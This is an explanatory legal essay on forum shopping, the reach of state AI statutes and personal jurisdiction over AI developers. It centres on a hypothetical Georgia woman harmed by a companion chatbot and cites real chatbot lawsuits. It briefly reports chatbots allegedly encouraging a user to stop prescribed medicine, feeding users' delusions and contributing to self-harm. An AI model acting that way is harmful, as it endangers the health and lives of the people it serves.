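# Forum shopping and the out-of-state reach of state AI laws

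## How one AI harm can fall under the laws of several states

Forum shopping is choosing, among the courts that could hear a case, the one that looks most favourable. Plaintiffs do it when they decide where to file. Defendants do it by trying to move a case elsewhere or by naming a court in the contract in advance. Both sides have many options in the United States because each of the fifty states has its own courts and its own law, and a claim that fails in one state may succeed in another.

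Artificial intelligence (AI) makes disputes across state lines common. A developer, meaning the company that trains an AI model or builds the AI product, usually offers the same product nationwide, but the law on the harm it may cause comes mostly from the states. According to the Congressional Research Service's survey *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), people who sue over health-related AI products rely primarily on state law. The result is a patchwork of differing state laws on AI, with no single federal rule in their place.

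State AI laws are multiplying quickly, as chatbot legislation shows. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026) reports that twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September, including California, whose law is in force, and Georgia, whose law takes effect in 2027. Companion chatbots are meant to build a personal, continuing relationship with the user, mostly through text. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) gives Character.AI and Replika as examples.

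### Three powers under one name

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" for three different state powers, and much of the confusion about out-of-state lawsuits comes from mixing them up.

The power to make rules covers legislation and rules made by judges. Kaczorowska-Ireland, in *Jurisdiction*, quotes a standard American definition, under which a state uses this power when it makes its law "applicable to the activities, relations, or status of persons". The power to judge belongs to the state's courts, which hear a dispute and bind the parties to the result. The power to enforce lets the state make the loser comply, for example by seizing money in a bank account. Ryngaert (2019), in *Jurisdiction*, calls the three powers interrelated and even sequential, since a state that makes rules will normally want them enforced.

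Both scholars write about countries. US states have the same three powers, but the Constitution ties them to one another more closely than any treaty does most countries. For example, Georgia must generally honour a California court's judgment, but France has no such duty to Brazil.

The court that hears a case, the law that governs it, and the place where the winner collects can be in different states. A Georgia court may hear a case and decide that California law governs it. Or the Georgia court may order a company to pay when the company keeps no money in Georgia, so the winner has to collect somewhere else.

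### Courts, tort and statute

Every state has both state and federal courts. State courts hear most injury cases, and the state's highest court has final authority on that state's law. Federal courts hear cases under federal law, as well as disputes between citizens of different states if more than $75,000 is at stake. In the second kind of case, the judge still applies state law to the injury. Moving from state to federal court therefore changes the judge, the procedure and the jury pool, but in principle not the rules on who must pay.

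Those rules come partly from judges and partly from legislatures. Tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful injury, is largely common law, which judges have developed case by case. Legislatures pass statutes. Some statutes contain a private right of action, which lets injured people sue under the statute themselves, while others leave enforcement to officials such as the state attorney general.

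At present, liability for AI harms depends mostly on judge-made law. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, regards ordinary negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant was careless. In a products liability case, the plaintiff has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but doesn't have to show carelessness. No state court has clearly settled whether software counts as a product.

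In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against the company behind Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the alleged lack of age verification, but dismissed the parts of the product claim that rested on what the chatbot expressed. The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, so an appeal court is unlikely to review the ruling. Another state's courts could easily decide that a chatbot is not a product. A plaintiff there would then have to prove carelessness, while a plaintiff in Florida who had the same conversation with the same chatbot would have to prove only a defect.

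Plaintiffs can plead several legal theories at once. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of the Superior Court of California, brought together twelve suits over OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. The lawyers who asked for the order listed claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practice, most of which were pleaded together in each suit. In four of the suits, they also argued that OpenAI broke a California criminal statute against aiding suicide and that the breach itself counts as negligence. A statute can thus enter a case through a common-law claim, which is one reason it matters which state's statutes the court will consider.

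Congress has passed no general law on liability for AI harms. The proposed AI LEAD Act, which Ramakrishnan describes, would create a federal right to sue developers on products-liability principles. Until Congress passes such a law, the states set the rules. Rubenstein, in *Federalism & Algorithms*, points out that protecting the health and safety of residents is a long-established and secure part of state authority. A federal law can displace, or preempt, state law, but the absence of one cannot.

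### A user in Georgia, a company in California

Suppose that a woman who lives in Georgia talks every evening for months with a companion chatbot. The chatbot encourages her to stop taking her epilepsy medicine. She stops, has a seizure at home and breaks her hip. The company that trained the model and runs the service incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California. It has no office in Georgia, but Georgians can sign up like anyone else. (The broken hip matters, because negligence law covers purely emotional or financial loss only in narrow circumstances.)

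Her case could be heard in Georgia, where she was injured, in California, where the company made its decisions about the product, or in Delaware, where the company has its legal home. Each of these states has federal courts as well as its own. The terms of service may name another place.

A judge in California or Georgia will not necessarily apply that state's own law, because Georgia has an interest in protecting a resident and California has an interest in how companies behave within its borders.

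Real plaintiffs in Georgia have made different choices. Mark Walters, a Georgia resident, sued OpenAI for libel in a state court in Gwinnett County, Georgia. Walters's *Complaint* (2023) describes the defendant as a Delaware company with its principal office in San Francisco, so the parties' locations are almost the same as in the epilepsy case. A federal court docketed the complaint in July 2023, but the case was back before the Gwinnett County court by November 2024, the date of OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024).

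Darian DeCruise, a college student in Georgia, sued OpenAI in California. He alleges that ChatGPT convinced him that he was a prophet and drove him into psychosis, according to *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. The Superior Court of California lists his suit as a San Diego case.

Like DeCruise, other plaintiffs from outside California have sued there. Irwin, a Wisconsin resident, sued OpenAI in San Francisco (*Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2025). So did the heirs of a Connecticut woman whose son killed her at their home in Greenwich; they allege that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her (Fortune, 2025). These plaintiffs may have had reasons other than friendlier law. A company can hardly dispute the power of the courts at its own headquarters, so filing there spares the plaintiff an early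 fight over jurisdiction, and lawyers who already have a dozen similar cases in California have practical reasons to file the next one there.

Defendants also shop for forums. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, tried to move a user's privacy suit from California to Texas under a forum-selection clause, a contract term that fixes in advance where disputes must be heard. The judge refused because Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, as reported in Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. OpenAI has fought to keep a suit by the state of Florida away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

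State officials tend to sue in their own states. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, each in a court of their own state. The suits share long identical passages and the same outside lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) observed in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these suits and the Florida case put many of the same claims before nine state courts in parallel. Those courts could reach different conclusions.

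### Conflicting laws and stricter laws

For the company, a lot depends on how the states' laws differ.

Two state laws truly conflict when obeying one means breaking the other. Suppose Georgia required chatbot companies to notify the parents of any child who talks about self-harm, and Oregon forbade them to tell parents without the child's consent. (Neither state has such a law.) A company could obey both if each law applied only within its own state, by notifying the parents of children in Georgia but not those of children in Oregon. The conflict arises when both laws cover the same child, such as one who lives in Georgia and attends boarding school in Oregon, or when one state applies its law to conduct in another state, which is called extraterritorial reach.

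Two state laws that differ only in strictness are much easier to comply with, because obeying the stricter one satisfies both. If one state requires a chatbot to remind users every three hours that it is not human, and another requires the reminder every hour, an hourly reminder meets both requirements.

The twelve recent chatbot statutes that Tobey and colleagues compared have common aims, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine and protecting minors, but they cover different products and impose different duties. California's newest law lets operators either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Adam's Law*). New York's law bans twelve categories of unsafe features for minors and requires several methods of checking age, at least one of which must work without a government identity document (LaCasse, *New York's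 governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). On these points, a company could comply with both laws by checking ages the way New York requires and giving every minor the protections of both states.

A company can comply with two states' laws by meeting every duty in both, even if neither law is stricter in every respect. This is impossible if a duty in one contradicts a duty in the other. New York, for example, requires providers to delete users' age data once they have completed the age check. If another state required them to keep the same data as proof of the check, the two laws would be in true conflict.

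### Safeguards in the model and safeguards in the product

The cost of a stricter law also depends on where the safeguard sits.

A product-level measure is one that the company can switch on for users in a single state. Examples include an age check at sign-up and an on-screen notice that the user is talking to a machine. The company needs to know only roughly where the user is.

A model-level measure is part of the model or its training, so it is the same in every state. Developers commonly adjust a model after its initial training with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a trial-and-error process that rewards the model for answers people prefer. They can use this method to train a model not to encourage anyone to stop taking prescribed medicine. They can also leave text that promotes self-harm out of the training data.

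Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* that a state that regulates training in effect regulates the whole country, because training takes months and laboratories cannot train a separate model for each state's requirements. That seems right for the big initial training run. Later adjustments are cheaper, so a developer could in principle keep a special version for one state, but it would then have to test and maintain two models, and there seems to be little reason to do that for Georgia alone.

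In the epilepsy case, the distinction determines who benefits from a lawsuit. An age check would not have helped the user, who was an adult, but a model that did not talk her out of her medicine would have. If a Georgia judgment led the company to retrain its model, users in Ohio would get the safer version too. When a firm makes such a change outside the regulating state in order to keep selling inside it, that is an extraterritorial effect. In *Garcia*, by contrast, the court singled out the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, which a company could add for Florida alone.

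Scholars disagree about whether states should keep writing different rules. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, encourage states to try new policies but want them to work toward harmony, which they consider critical to reducing developers' compliance burden. Rubenstein thinks friction between governments is often a sign of legitimate disagreement and worth having. A narrower question is whether the patchwork of state laws weakens or strengthens developers' incentives to be careful. Some argue that it weakens them, because developers spend money tracking fifty sets of rules and a well-advised company can steer cases toward lenient courts and lenient law. Others argue that it strengthens them, because a developer that sells in every state has to account for the strictest state's law, and the protections it builds into the model for that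 state also protect people elsewhere.

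## What state AI laws cover and who may sue under them

An injured person can sue under a state's AI statute only if the statute covers the company, the company has broken a duty the statute imposes, and the statute contains a private right of action. Few of the best-known state AI laws contain a private right of action.

### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for frontier models, the most heavily trained general-purpose AI models. California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), came first and took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the text in AGORA,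 an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

A "catastrophic" risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also do so in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The epilepsy case falls far below that threshold. A "critical safety incident" can involve a single injury if the developer loses control of the model, but a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in an ordinary conversation is not really out of control.

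New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher than California's law, but the legislature amended it in March 2026. The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois's SB 315 also follows California's law but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028.

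The other laws that developers most often have to consider cover quite different things:

- The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA, forbids building AI systems for certain harmful purposes, such as manipulating people into harm or discriminating unlawfully. It depends on intent, so a company that was merely careless doesn't break it.
- Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, would have required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature replaced it with SB 26-189 before it took effect. The new law deals mainly with information: a company that uses software to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home must tell the people affected, explain refusals and offer a human review where feasible.
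- Minnesota's HF 1606 bans services that make realistic nude images of identifiable people.
- Chatbot laws, such as California's SB 243, require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to have a protocol for conversations about suicide.

The table shows how these laws stood in early December 2026. Most of the dates come from Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, which the law firm updates monthly.

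| Law | Start | What brings a company under it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (frontier models) | In force since January 2026 | Training a frontier model; its duties name no place | Attorney general; safety staff, over retaliation |
| New York RAISE Act (frontier models) | 1 January 2027 | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model at least partly in New York | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services |
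| Illinois SB 315 (frontier models) | 1 January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | For the disclosure filing, the same test as New York's; its other duties name no place | Attorney general; the state emergency agency, over missed filings |
| Texas TRAIGA (harmful purposes) | In force since January 2026 | Doing business in Texas, making a product Texans use, or developing or deploying AI there | Attorney general |
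| Colorado SB 26-189 (automated decisions) | 1 January 2027 | Automated decisions about consumers, whom the 2024 law defined as Colorado residents | The state; individuals, under existing discrimination law |
| Minnesota HF 1606 (fake nude images) | In force since August 2026 | Running such a service; one of the parties must live in Minnesota | The person depicted; attorney general |
| California SB 243 (companion chatbots) | In force since January 2026 | Offering a companion chatbot to "a user in the state" | Anyone whom a violation injures |
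| New Hampshire chapter 270 (chatbots and children) | In force since January 2026 | Running an AI chat service that knowingly steers a child toward serious harm | The child or a parent; attorney general |
| Oregon SB 1546 (AI companions) | 1 January 2027 | Operating an AI companion | Injured individuals |

Three of the four laws on frontier models or automated decisions were not yet in force, but three of the four laws that clearly let injured people sue already were in force.

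State AI laws vary considerably in the wording that ties them to the state. New York's law requires only that one of three activities happen partly in the state. One of these is "deploying" a model, which means making it available to others, so a company that trains its models entirely in California but has customers in Manhattan should expect to comply. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* likewise concludes that all three frontier laws cover "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world".

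Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the words "in whole or in part in this State" only in the section that requires large developers to file a disclosure statement. The sections on frameworks, audits and incident reports apply to every developer that meets the size thresholds, wherever it does business. California's SB 53 has the same gap. This rarely matters in practice because most frontier developers have users in every state, but a court that had to set a geographic limit would have to look outside the text for one.

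### Officials, employees and injured people

Private plaintiffs can't shop among the frontier laws, because those laws give them no claim. The Illinois statute reserves its main civil penalties for the attorney general and creates no private right of action. In New York, the attorney general and an office within the Department of Financial Services enforce the law, according to Davis Polk. California's attorney general enforces the civil penalty under SB 53 (Morrison Foerster 2025), and Texas likewise leaves enforcement of TRAIGA to its attorney general.

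Employees are a partial exception. SB 53 forbids developers to punish safety staff who report serious dangers, and employees who are punished can seek an injunction and recover legal fees. Illinois has a similar prohibition, but its main civil penalties don't cover retaliation. That leaves employees to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the AI law expressly preserves. New York dropped its whistleblower provisions from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Connecticut has protected employees of frontier developers since October 2026, but its penalties of up to $1,000 per violation are very small for companies of that size.

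These differences give whistleblowers some reason to prefer one state over another, but little opportunity to choose. An engineer who lives and works in San Francisco will normally sue there. The laws also protect few people, because California and Illinois both mainly protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents.

Plaintiffs may also be able to use a frontier law indirectly. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful" business practice and lets private plaintiffs sue over violations of other laws. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed such a claim over a federal banking statute even though Congress had repealed that statute's own private right of action. A customer might try the same with SB 53, but the plaintiff must have lost money or property and can win only an injunction or the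 return of money, not damages for an injury. It is also unsettled whether SB 53 rules out such claims by reserving its penalty for the attorney general.

These laws have a more practical use as a source of evidence. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety commitments. A plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case in Georgia can use the framework a company published under the California law to argue that it ignored its own precautions. The Illinois audits will add to this evidence, since developers must publish a redacted version of each report.

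### Where plaintiffs do have a choice

Private rights of action matter most in the chatbot laws. Under SB 243, a person injured by a violation can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, along with legal fees. When the law passed, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* reported that this provision was drawing attention because it could lead to significant damage claims. The $1,000 minimum matters more to people with small or hard-to-measure losses than to someone with a hospital bill, and the fees make it easier for them to find a lawyer. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the bill's remedies also come on top of those under other laws, so a plaintiff can add an SB 243 claim to a negligence claim.

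Oregon's law has the same $1,000 minimum. New Hampshire's also sets a minimum of $1,000 per violation, but only children and their parents can claim it, and only if the service knowingly directed a message at the child to encourage things like self-harm, drug use or violence. In July 2027, Adam's Law will add another private claim in California, for children who suffer actual harm from violations of certain parts of that law.

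Other states rely on officials to enforce their laws. New York has two companion chatbot laws, one in force and one taking effect in January 2027, and both carry civil penalties. Georgia's chatbot law, which takes effect in July 2027, provides for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. If teenagers in Georgia and Oregon had the same conversation with the same chatbot, only the one in Oregon would have a statute to sue under.

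Washington took a middle course by allowing private suits only for some injuries. From January 2027, breaking its chatbot law will count as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which private plaintiffs can enforce. The Act compensates only injury to "business or property", and the state's supreme court held in *Ambach v. French* (2009) that this does not include personal injury. A user who paid for a misleading subscription could therefore sue under the Act, but a user who broke her hip in a seizure would need a different claim. Laws with a private right of action can differ greatly in what plaintiffs can recover.

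Minnesota's law is the most favourable to plaintiffs. A person depicted in a fake nude image can recover up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees, and the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful use of the service. The Minnesota Legislature's *H.F.No. 1606* lets a court hear the case only if the plaintiff or the defendant lives in Minnesota, so an Ohioan cannot use it to sue a company in Nevada. A Minnesotan can sue the same company even if the person who made the image was in Ohio. Whether the Constitution lets a Minnesota court bind that company is a separate question.

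Utah's law on similar images, which takes effect in January 2027, also allows private suits but protects a service that has proper safeguards and follows them. A victim with ties to both states would clearly prefer to sue in Minnesota.

Common-law claims offer the widest choice, because every state has them and almost any injury can lead to one. Legislatures have begun to adjust these claims for AI, in opposite directions. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Since July 2026, Wyoming has shielded developers from damages when someone else used the system to break the law or cause harm, unless the system was made mainly for illegal purposes. If a chatbot user attacked someone after planning the crime with the chatbot's help, and the victim's family sued the developer,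 the developer could invoke that shield in Wyoming but would have no equivalent in California.

Utah has changed its libel law too. Since May 2026, a person must notify the publisher before suing over digitally created content, and can recover only actual damages if the publisher removes the content within ten days. A plaintiff such as Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT, would probably prefer to sue in another state.

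### Whether any of the laws contradict each other

None of the duties in the table contradicts another, so one developer can obey all of them.

California, Illinois and New York set different deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents, but a developer can meet all of them by reporting to each state within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Illinois starts counting at that point, which may be days before the developer is certain. It allows 72 hours, the same as New York, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California allows 15 days after the developer discovers the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police.

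An early report may be incomplete or wrong, but both California and Illinois allow developers to file amended reports later. The two states define a critical safety incident in almost identical words, so an event that counts in one should also count in the other. A company still has to send separate reports to different agencies. A federal reporting standard of similar strength would reduce this duplication, because the state agencies could accept compliance with it in place of their own rules.

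A duty to publish in one state could clash with a duty of secrecy in another. California and Illinois avoid this by letting developers redact whatever they must to comply with other federal or state laws. New York's duty to delete age data could clash with a duty elsewhere to keep records. The Illinois duty to keep audit reports for as long as a model is in use, plus five years, does not conflict with New York's, because there is no reason to include users' ages in audit reports.

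State AI laws come closest to a real contradiction on mental health. Since August 2025, Illinois has forbidden licensed therapists to let AI detect a client's emotions or mental state. Oregon will require operators of AI companions to use evidence-based methods to detect suicidal thoughts. An Illinois therapist who offered a companion chatbot both to clients and to users in Oregon could have to build a feature for Oregon that is illegal in Illinois. The therapist could turn the feature on only for users in Oregon, which works unless a client travels between the two states. General developers don't face this problem, because the Illinois ban applies to therapists and the Oregon duty applies to companies that run AI companions.

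Minnesota's ban on fake nude image services is stricter than other states' laws but does not conflict with them, since no state requires anyone to offer such a service. Some of the many narrower laws that Orrick lists may truly conflict, but most of them regulate insurers, political campaigns, employers and landlords, and few put duties on companies that train models. For developers, the burden of differing state laws comes mostly from the number of separate duties. How much companies reduce that burden by adopting one nationwide policy is an empirical question.

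### Where a state's statute stops

The woman in Georgia would like to sue under California's chatbot law, since her own state's isn't in force yet and gives private parties no right to sue. SB 243's wording gives her an argument that she can. In the bill analysis that the California Legislature published, an operator is someone who makes a companion chatbot platform "available to a user in the state". The company has users in California, so it is an operator. Any "person" injured by a violation may sue, and read literally, the law doesn't require the injured person to be the user in California.

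Courts usually presume that a legislature is regulating events inside its own state, and they apply a law to events elsewhere only if the legislature made that intention clear. This is a rule of interpretation, so a legislature can override it with clearer wording. A court considers constitutional limits on extraterritorial reach only after deciding that the statute was meant to apply.

The leading California case is *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). Three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona sued their employer Oracle, a software company headquartered in California, for unpaid overtime. The California Supreme Court held that the state's overtime law covered the full days they had worked in California, even though they lived elsewhere. But they could not use the Unfair Competition Law to recover for work they had done in other states. They argued that Oracle had decided in California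 to treat them as ineligible for overtime, but the court answered that the illegal act was failing to pay them, not making that decision.

In Illinois, the main authority is *Avery v. State Farm* (2005). The insurer had paid for car repairs that used parts not made by the original manufacturers, and customers across the country sued it as a class. They won a judgment of more than $1 billion, which the Illinois Supreme Court overturned. On the consumer-fraud claim, the court asked whether the events of each transaction had happened "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. One of the plaintiffs, Michael Avery, lived in Louisiana, where he had his accident and his car was repaired. The court held that designing the policy at State Farm's Illinois headquarters was not enough.

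New York's highest court reached a similar result in *Goshen v. Mutual Life Insurance* (2002). A Florida man had bought a life insurance policy in Florida from a New York company and claimed that its marketing had deceived him. The court held that New York's consumer-protection law requires the deception to happen in New York, so devising the scheme there isn't enough. The ruling rests on the wording of that statute, but in *Global Reinsurance v. Equitas* (2012) the same court described the presumption against applying New York law outside the state as well established.

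These decisions make the Georgia woman's claim difficult. She lived in Georgia, and she talked to the chatbot and was injured there. The argument that the company designed the chatbot in California resembles the one that failed in all three cases. The reference to users in the state also suggests that California's legislators were thinking of people in California. If she had spent a month in San Francisco and talked to the chatbot there, she could at least rely on those conversations, as the Oracle instructors relied on their days in California.

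Her best reply is *Diamond Multimedia v. Superior Court* (1999), in which the California Supreme Court let investors from other states sue over the manipulation of share prices. The presumption didn't bar their claims because the unlawful conduct took place in California. SB 243 requires an operator to maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and a company meets or fails that duty where its staff do the work. On that view, the violation happened at headquarters, and only its effects reached Georgia. Under *Sullivan*, the outcome depends on which act the statute makes illegal, so this argument is stronger than it first appears. It fits the duty to maintain a protocol better than the duty to tell users that the chatbot isn't human, because a company breaches the second duty where the user is.

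She would still have to prove a violation, and a court may decide that encouraging someone to stop taking epilepsy medicine isn't self-harm content.

Terms of service that choose California law would not necessarily help either. In *Cotter v. Lyft* (2014), a federal judge in California refused to let the ride-hailing company's drivers in other states use California's wage laws, even though their contracts selected California law. A contract that chooses a state's law also adopts that law's limits, and California's wage laws did not cover work in other states.

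The presumption applies to statutes. Negligence and most product claims come from judge-made law, so she can bring them in California or in Georgia without showing that any legislature intended to cover her. The court would then have to decide which state's rules to apply.

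## Where an AI developer can be sued

Before a court can apply any state's law to the company in the epilepsy case, it needs power over the company, known as personal jurisdiction. The Fourteenth Amendment's due process guarantee sets the outer limit on that power. As the Supreme Court reads it, a state's courts cannot bind a company that has too few ties to the state.

### The developer's home states

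Under general jurisdiction, a plaintiff can sue a company in the states where it is incorporated and headquartered, over any claim, wherever the events happened. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), 22 residents of Argentina sued the German carmaker in California, alleging that its Argentine subsidiary had helped the military dictatorship abduct and torture workers. Daimler sold many cars in California through an American subsidiary. The Supreme Court held that these sales didn't give California courts general jurisdiction, because a company with large sales in every state could then be sued in any of them over events anywhere.

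The woman in Georgia can therefore sue in California or in Delaware, even though nothing in her case happened in Delaware. She can't sue in New York merely because the company has a million subscribers there.

### The state where the harm happened

Outside its home states, a company can normally be sued only over claims connected with its dealings in the state where it is sued. This is called specific jurisdiction, and the main recent case is *Ford v. Montana* (2021). Markkaya Gullett died in Montana when her Ford Explorer crashed. Ford had built the car in Kentucky, a dealer had first sold it in Washington state, and later owners had brought it to Montana. Ford argued that nothing it did in Montana had caused the crash. The Supreme Court held that a claim must "arise out of or relate to" the company's dealings in the state, and that "relate to" doesn't require those dealings to have caused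 the harm. Ford could be sued in Montana because it had advertised, sold and repaired the same model there for years.

In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), 678 people sued in California over the blood thinner Plavix, and 592 of them lived in other states. The company had sold almost 187 million Plavix pills in California, but the out-of-state plaintiffs had not bought the drug, taken it or fallen ill there. The U.S. Supreme Court held that California courts could not hear their claims because the claims were not sufficiently connected to the state.

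A plaintiff's own ties to a state don't give its courts jurisdiction over a defendant either. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), a police officer at Atlanta's airport seized about $97,000 in cash from two gamblers on their way to Nevada, where they had a home. The gamblers felt the loss in Nevada, but the officer had no dealings with that state, so they could not sue him there.

The woman in Georgia has a stronger case than Gullett's family had. The company signed her up in Georgia, sent messages to her there for months, and she had her seizure there. If she later moved to Oregon, she could not sue there, for the reason in *Walden*. A man who had the same conversations in Alabama could not join her suit in Georgia, for the reason in *Bristol-Myers Squibb*. (His address is not the obstacle. *Keeton v. Hustler* (1984) let a New Yorker sue a magazine in New Hampshire over copies sold there.)

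She also needs a basis in Georgia's own law. Georgia's statute on out-of-state defendants covers anyone who transacts business in the state. It also covers one that causes an injury there from outside, if the company regularly does business in Georgia or earns substantial revenue from services people use there. A company with paying subscribers in Georgia probably meets both tests.

Jurisdiction over a developer would be less clear if it only licensed its model to a start-up that ran the chatbot. In *J. McIntyre v. Nicastro* (2011), a metal-cutting machine injured a worker in New Jersey. Its English maker had sold it through an independent American distributor, and the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no power over the maker, although no five justices agreed on the reason. A developer that only supplies a model could make a similar argument. Plaintiffs do sue such suppliers.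 *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that the judge in the Character.AI case in Florida let a claim go forward against Google as the maker of a component.

### Consent by registration

States require companies that do certain kinds of local business to register. Under a Pennsylvania statute, a company that registers agrees to be sued there over anything. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), a railway worker from Virginia used that statute to sue over a cancer he blamed on his work in Virginia and Ohio, and the Supreme Court upheld the statute 5–4. Justice Alito, who supplied the fifth vote, suggested that such statutes may still violate the dormant Commerce Clause, the limit on state laws that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce.

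Georgia's courts have created the same rule. In *Cooper Tire v. McCall* (2021), the Georgia Supreme Court let a Florida man sue an out-of-state tire maker in Georgia over a crash in Florida because the company had registered in Georgia. The chatbot company has no office in Georgia, and selling online across state lines generally doesn't require registration. But if it has registered, for instance because some of its engineers work from Atlanta, the man in Alabama could sue it in Georgia.

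### Products offered in every state at once

An online company usually treats every state alike, which makes it hard to tell whether it has aimed its conduct at any one state. The Supreme Court expressly declined to consider internet transactions in *Ford*, and the lower courts disagree with one another on the question.

In *Johnson v. TheHuffingtonPost.com* (2021), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that a Texan could not sue the news site for libel in Texas. Texans could read the article and see advertisements beside it, but so could everyone else, and the story had nothing to do with Texas.

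The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, took a broader view in *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025). Shopify, a Canadian company, processes payments for online shops. Briskin bought something on his phone in California and alleged that Shopify had installed tracking software on it and profited from his data. Shopify argued that it operated nationwide and did nothing particular to California. A three-judge panel ruled for Shopify, but a larger panel then ruled for Briskin.

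According to Bloomberg Law's *Shopify En Banc Loss Opens Courthouse Doors for E-Commerce Cases*, the en banc Ninth Circuit found that Shopify had aimed its conduct at California, that the claims arose from that conduct, and that it was fair to make the company defend itself there. Public Citizen's *En Banc Ninth Circuit Rejects Differential Targeting Requirement for E-Commerce Personal Jurisdiction* quotes the new test, under which a platform's contacts with a state must be its "own choice" and not "random, isolated, or fortuitous". The majority also overruled earlier decisions that had required, for jurisdiction, that a company treat the state differently from others. It thought this requirement perverse because a company that dealt with all the states could use it to avoid suit in each, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal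 Jurisdiction Law* (2025).

The law firm Wiley calls *Briskin* an outlier in *Ninth Circuit Privacy Ruling Could Be Used to Expand Potential Forums* (2025), noting that other courts have been reluctant to allow suits in a state that a product reached only because a customer there chose to use it. *Briskin* doesn't bind courts in Georgia, but the woman there may not need it. In *Louis Vuitton v. Mosseri* (2013), the federal appeals court that covers Georgia let Louis Vuitton sue an out-of-state seller in Florida because his website had sold counterfeit bags to people there. A paid chatbot subscription looks more like those sales than like a news article that anyone can read. If she had a free account, the company would have a better argument, though it still chose to send her messages every evening. A company that wants to avoid Georgia's courts can refuse sign-ups from Georgia, though it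 would lose those customers.

### The courts open to the woman in Georgia

A federal court can usually reach the same defendants as the courts of the state where it sits. If more than $75,000 is at stake, the woman can therefore choose among the following courts.

| Court | Source of its power over the company | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia state court | She used the chatbot and broke her hip there | Move the case to federal court in Georgia |
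| Federal court in Georgia | The same | Ask for a transfer to another federal court |
| California state court | Headquarters | Ask the court to decline the case as inconvenient |
| Federal court in California | Headquarters | Ask for a transfer |
| State or federal court in Delaware | Incorporation | The same as in California |
| Pennsylvania state court | Registration, if the company registered there | Move the case to federal court in Pennsylvania, then ask for a transfer |
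| The court or arbitrator named in the terms of service | Her agreement, if it binds her | Hold her to it |

### Why plaintiffs travel to California

A defendant can often move a case from state court to the federal court in the same state (called removal). The company could remove the epilepsy case from Georgia state court because it and the woman come from different states. Under a federal statute, however, a defendant sued in its own state's courts cannot remove the case if the only ground is that the parties come from different states. Congress gave federal courts these cases partly to protect outsiders from local prejudice, and a California company has little need for that protection before a California jury.

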